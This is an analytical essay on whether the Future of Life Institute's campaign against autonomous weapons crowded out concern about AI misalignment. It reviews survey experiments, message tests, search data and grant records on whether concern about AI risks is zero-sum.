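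Founders Pledge took escalation between nuclear powers very seriously. Rules for encounters between machines deal with that danger directly, which FLI's proposed ban would not, though a hotline does nothing to prevent mass killing with cheap drones. States also find such measures easier to accept because they give up less. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping's 2024 promise about nuclear launch was closer to these measures than to anything FLI had asked for in Geneva.

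Campaigners can reply that confidence-building measures would make autonomous weapons seem normal and do nothing for the civilians those weapons might kill. That objection is fair for someone concerned with the laws of war, but it has less force for people who came to the subject through catastrophic risk, since they were mostly trying to prevent a great-power war or an uncontrolled race.

InfluenceWatch lists Founders Pledge among FLI's past funders. That connection would lead one to expect a friendly verdict on FLI's approach, so Founders Pledge's preference for other measures is more persuasive than it would be from a rival. If its report is right, donors worried about catastrophe had good reason to fund work on the risks of military AI, and the complaint against FLI should be that it spent much of its effort on a remedy that was unlikely to solve a worthwhile problem.

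Each diverted dollar also did less harm as funding for AI safety grew. Roff's grant would have increased the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's 2014 income by 11 per cent. By 2025 a single funder could offer $40 million for technical research at once, and the AI companies had their own safety teams. FLI spent least on weapons when misalignment researchers most needed money, and its spending grew only after they had much more. Any serious damage would have to date from before 2021, when FLI had at most $2.7 million to misdirect.

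## Experiments on whether one AI risk crowds out another

The complaint that the weapons campaign took attention away from misalignment assumes that people have a fixed amount of concern about AI, so that one fear can grow only if another shrinks. But concern may not be limited in the way a charity's budget is. Someone who watches a film about assassin drones might then worry less about misalignment, or might become more uneasy about AI in general. Randomised experiments can test the assumption.

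### Three experiments on extinction and present harms

The largest test concerns a different pair of worries, extinction and the harms that AI already causes. After FLI's pause letter and the extinction statement in 2023, many people who study biased algorithms or the treatment of workers objected that talk of extinction draws money, talent and regulators away from present harms, a complaint summarised in *Don’t slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023). Some of those who worry about extinction dispute that any such imbalance exists.

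Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in total for *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June, and let nobody take part twice. They balanced the samples for ideology and gender and registered their hypotheses in advance.

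In each experiment, one group read five headlines, each with an opening passage, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read five about AI's immediate harms, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in topic but not in tone.

Participants then rated existential risks, immediate harms and benefits. In February Hoes and Gilardi asked how likely AI was to cause, or be capable of causing, each problem. They later decided that this question combined likelihood and impact, so in May they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be. In June they asked all three questions.

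The table shows how much the existential headlines changed the ratings, compared with the control group. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect, adjusted for the number of hypotheses tested. Researchers usually look for a value below 0.05.

| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
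| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
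| Impact of immediate harms | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of immediate harms | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

The headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. Six of the seven estimated effects on ratings of immediate harms were also increases, though only the one from February is clearly more than chance. If people had a fixed amount of concern to divide among risks, ratings of immediate harms should have fallen.

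The exception is the fall of 0.42 points in the perceived impact of immediate harms in May, which narrowly missed statistical significance after adjustment and did not recur in June. The unadjusted p-value for June (0.45) implies a margin of error of about 0.3 points, so a fall as large as the one in May is hard to reconcile with the June data. Half of the May participants were British, so a difference between the two countries may explain the results, but chance is a simpler explanation.

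The control group read nothing, which weakens the design. The small rises in ratings for immediate harms may show only that people who have just read five alarming headlines about AI give higher ratings to anything alarming about it. That would still count against the idea that people have a fixed amount of concern, but the effect would be shallow and probably brief.

### What follows for weapons and misalignment

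Hoes and Gilardi's experiments tested whether hearing about extinction makes people care less about present harms. Critics of the weapons campaign claim the reverse, that hearing about a near and concrete danger makes people care less about a distant and abstract one. The present harms that most concerned participants were things like bias, misinformation and job losses, not drones.

The results still count against the critics' general assumption that people have a fixed amount of concern about AI, since each worry would then crowd out the other. But concern about immediate harms could still crowd out concern about existential risk, even if the reverse doesn't happen. Participants thought AI much more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, and people may hold on more firmly to a worry that seems probable than to one that seems far-fetched. Five headlines were enough to raise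 concern about existential risk, which suggests that this concern is not firmly held and might fall as easily.

Hoes and Gilardi's data would help here, because the group that read about immediate harms also rated existential risks. Their article charts the ratings of all four groups in June but gives estimated effects only for the existential headlines. The data are public, so anyone could compare the group that read about immediate harms with the control group. A closer test would be to show one group the first *Slaughterbots* film and another group an unrelated film of the same length, then ask both about misalignment.

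Ratings are also a limited measure of priorities, because a participant can give every danger a ten. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) made people choose. Philip Trippenbach works for the Seismic Foundation, an advocacy group that wants to mobilise the public about AI risk. On 20 and 21 October 2025, he and his colleagues tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. Each respondent saw fifteen sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling message in each set.

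Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did modestly well, mainly among Trump voters and the oldest respondents. A test that ranks messages always puts one last, so the result cannot show that hearing about weapons lowers concern about extinction. It does suggest that newspapers would put almost any competing topic on the front page ahead of extinction. It also gives some support to the campaign's defenders, who thought it was easier to reach people by talking about weapons, although weapons of mass destruction are a broader theme than autonomous drones.

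Trippenbach and colleagues also looked at internet searches, which come closer to showing whether attention to a concrete harm affects attention to catastrophic risk. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the pause letter, the extinction statement and the Bletchley summit, then rose in late August 2025, when newspapers reported on suicides involving chatbots. A concrete harm apparently got people interested in governing AI, as the campaign's supporters hoped weapons would. But searches for "AI extinction" remained extremely low, so there is no sign that this interest spread to catastrophic risk.

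### Worry and attention on other subjects

Psychologists have studied the same question on other subjects, and call the idea that one worry crowds out another the "finite pool of worry". Elke Weber, who studies how people judge climate risk, popularized it with the example of Argentine farmers who became less concerned about the climate as they became more concerned about politics.

The Covid-19 pandemic provided a much larger test, because it gave nearly everyone a new fear at once. British researchers who had surveyed people about climate change in April 2019 asked again in June 2020 and found little sign that concern had fallen. In 2023 Matthew Sisco, Weber and other colleagues reported that people had paid less attention to climate change during the pandemic but had not become less worried about it. People who worried more about the pandemic also tended to worry more about climate change.

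If AI is similar, the weapons campaign could have reduced newspaper coverage of misalignment without making any reader less concerned about it. Whether that matters depends on what the lost coverage would have achieved. In 2017, few journalists took misalignment seriously, so an editor who turned down a story about killer robots would probably have run one about self-driving cars rather than misalignment.

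### Whether people came to picture armed robots

Safety researchers also feared that the public would come to picture misalignment as robots with guns. The press was already using such images before FLI's weapons letter. On FLI's website, Max Tegmark complained that articles about warnings like Stephen Hawking's, the best known of which came in 2014, usually carried a picture of an evil-looking robot with a weapon. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which had used that name since 2013, may have reinforced the image, but the *Terminator* films had been supplying it since 1984.

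In 2013 Charli Carpenter, an American political scientist, surveyed Americans to check Human Rights Watch's claim that autonomous weapons offended the public conscience. A majority opposed the weapons, including a majority of military personnel, as she reported in Duck of Minerva's *How not to measure the public conscience* (2016). Carpenter also varied the wording of a question about the campaign to test the effect of its name. Support was the same for the "Campaign to Stop Killer Robots" and "a campaign to ban the use of fully autonomous weapons". She concluded that people fear the machines rather than the label, though she thought the label did affect media coverage.

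Michael Horowitz, another political scientist who had run experiments on the subject, doubted how much can be learned from such surveys. In *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (Duck of Minerva, 2016), he pointed out that a question about autonomous weapons mixes views on autonomy with views on weapons, because someone who opposes all weapons will oppose these too. He added that many people have no settled opinion, so their answers are unstable.

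Horowitz's objection matters for the dispute about FLI because if people dislike the weapons simply because they are weapons, the campaign may not have taught them anything about AI. Later research is mixed. *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* contrasts opinion polls, which often find opposition, with American experiments in which support depends on the scenario. Many of those experiments used terrorists as targets, which may have raised approval. In one large American experiment, attitudes depended heavily on whether people thought the machines were more prone to error than human-operated systems. Fear that a machine will do something its operators did not intend is fairly close to the worry about misalignment, so the two subjects may connect usefully for some people.

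Carpenter and a colleague also tested whether science fiction influences opinion on a ban. In an article for Good Authority, they noted that campaigners used images from popular culture and that the media repeated them. They found a link between watching science fiction and having reservations about robotics. But people who already distrust robots may enjoy films about dangerous ones, so the link does not show that the films changed anyone's mind.

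All of this evidence concerns attitudes to weapons and robots. To find out whether the campaign confused people about misalignment, a researcher would have to ask them to describe in their own words how AI might cause a catastrophe, and compare the answers of people who had seen the campaign's material with those of people who had not.

There is indirect evidence about what people have in mind when they worry about AI. Hoes and Gilardi analysed which answers tended to go together and found that existential and immediate risks formed separate groups, so participants did not treat all AI dangers as one. Trippenbach and colleagues report that about 60 per cent of people in several polls, including a British government survey in 2023, said they were concerned about losing control of AI. That share has held steady, but these people may be imagining either an AI that turns everything into paperclips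 or the Terminator. Trippenbach and colleagues thought that films such as *The Matrix* and *Terminator* helped people imagine a loss of control, but left them thinking of "killer robots" and superhero villains instead of a serious policy question. They did not mention the weapons campaign.

Experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* likewise blamed popular culture for polarised views of AI. But one of them also criticised the stories in Tegmark's and Bostrom's books about superintelligence, saying they were wonderful and very easy to talk about, but that this did not mean the greatest risk lay there. People who work on misalignment are therefore open to a version of their own complaint that vivid stories distract from greater risks, since the story of an AI that turns everything into paperclips is at least as vivid as images of armed drones.

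### The complaint from people who study weapons

Simmons-Edler and colleagues made the opposite complaint in 2024, that autonomous weapons had received "comparatively little attention of late" beside superintelligence. They thought academic concern had centred on cybersecurity, biological weapons, disinformation, fraud and AI that escapes control, while armed forces were already deploying a new generation of weapons. They cited a 2023 publication by FLI as an example of this focus, although others accuse FLI of paying too much attention to weapons.

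Their description of the academic literature is plausible for 2023 and 2024, but they did not measure attention or show that one subject had taken it from the other. An analysis of Google searches from January 2022 onwards, mainly about present harms, offers some evidence. After existential risk became prominent in spring 2023, searches for "lethal autonomous weapons" were about half a standard deviation lower than in the months between ChatGPT's release and that spring, which fits the complaint. But the analyst also estimated how searches for existential risk affected searches for weapons, allowing for general interest in AI, and found a change of +0.1 standard deviations, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.16 to +0.30. The fall therefore probably had another cause, though the analyst admitted that the model left out relevant influences.

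Experts still worry about weapons, at least as part of a broader category. When *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts for their top three concerns for 2025 to 2030, "weapons & cyberattacks" came first, with 26.8 per cent.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues also undercut the idea that people have a fixed amount of concern to divide among AI risks. They listed, as one danger of autonomous weapons, a public backlash that would lead to calls for limits on AI research in general. Someone who wants strict rules on advanced AI might regard that backlash as the main benefit of the weapons campaign.

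### The distraction argument and limited budgets

The most careful analysis of claims like these is by Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, who reconstructed the argument that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. They set it out with two premises:

1. Talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate the debate, leads companies to frame discussion around future risks, and leads politicians to legislate for the future.
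2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the real harms that AI causes today.

For each effect, they asked whether it exists, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would draw attention away from present harms. They thought ChatGPT was a simpler explanation for the rise in investment. On politics, they pointed out that California's governor had signed several bills on deepfakes and similar problems but vetoed one about catastrophic risk from the largest models. They concluded that the argument was largely unsupported, since attention and resources are "not always zero-sum".

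The philosophers conceded some trade-offs. A government worried about present harms might tell companies to remove biased and toxic material from training data, which might do nothing to prevent extinction. Risto Uuk, one of their co-authors, works for FLI, which has an obvious interest in the conclusion that its causes do not compete. The reasoning can still be judged on its merits.

Swoboda and colleagues thought that rules on present harms might also reduce existential risk, but this does little to defend the weapons campaign. The argument is reasonable for civilian AI, where a regulator who can inspect a model for bias can also inspect it for dangerous abilities. A treaty on drones would not give a regulator that kind of access to the companies that train advanced AI.

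A quicker reply to the distraction argument is that, by its logic, everything distracts from everything. One AI safety researcher wrote that a person could just as well call climate change a distraction from obesity, when the world has more than one problem. A reader objected with the example of a government that spends billions to rescue one man from Mars while neglecting far cheaper ways to save lives. The researcher had already accepted elsewhere that such trade-offs exist, since someone who gives a tenth of their income to fight climate change has nothing left to give for heart disease, and someone who spends a career on nuclear war cannot spend it on pandemics.

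The reply is therefore a good answer to claims about worry but not to claims about budgets. FLI had little money before 2021, so a critic could fairly ask why any of it went to weapons. After Buterin's gift, its main constraint was probably the time of its senior staff. The safety researcher who gave the reply added that campaigning for a cause raises the status of the people associated with it, and that status is relative, so one group's gain is another's loss. Competition for status may explain some of the bitterness in these disputes better than fear about public opinion does.

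*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes further, citing Hoes and Gilardi and advising readers to assume that claims of distraction are generally false. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments can't support advice that broad. Hoes was more careful, saying in a University of Zurich statement that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

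The analyst who studied the Google searches came to think that the argument about distraction drew attention away from the underlying disagreement about the size of the risks, and that people who agreed on their size would have little left to dispute. This is largely true of the weapons campaign too. Someone who thinks misaligned AI will probably kill everyone within ten years will resent FLI spending a week on drones, even if this makes nobody less worried about misalignment.

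### Funders, officials and researchers

Most people who answer public surveys do not decide what happens to AI. In June 2025, respondents in the five countries surveyed by the Seismic Foundation ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. Trippenbach and colleagues cite research suggesting that elites and institutions largely determine policy on subjects the public ranks low. Whether attention to weapons crowded out attention to misalignment therefore depends mainly on a small number of donors, officials and researchers, who may respond differently from people paid to rate headlines.

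Officials may worry about many risks, but their time is limited. At the Bletchley summit, three of the four discussions about risks covered subjects related to existential risk, and only one covered threats to democracy, rights and fairness. The organisers defended this choice by saying that other international bodies were already dealing with those threats. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that Hoes and Gilardi's result counts against simple distraction in individuals but treats the effects on agendas, funding, expertise and regulators as open questions. Researchers have also surveyed political elites less often than the public or AI experts, according to *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025).

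Grant records are more informative about funders than surveys are. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, after the extinction statement, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, roughly quadrupling its annual support. So at least one large donor did not abandon work on present harms. But Ford was never likely to fund work on misalignment. Donors who care about both subjects would be a better test, though there are few of them.

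For researchers, the equivalent question is how they divide their time, since a computer scientist can worry equally about weapons and misalignment but can write only so many papers. The surveys of researchers asked about their opinions instead. An experimenter could have foundation staff, legislative aides or researchers read about either weapons or something unrelated, then ask them to divide a fixed budget or number of working days among AI problems. Few such people would agree to take part, and they would probably divide an imaginary budget less carefully than a real one, but their answers would come closer to the decisions in dispute than ratings from one to ten.
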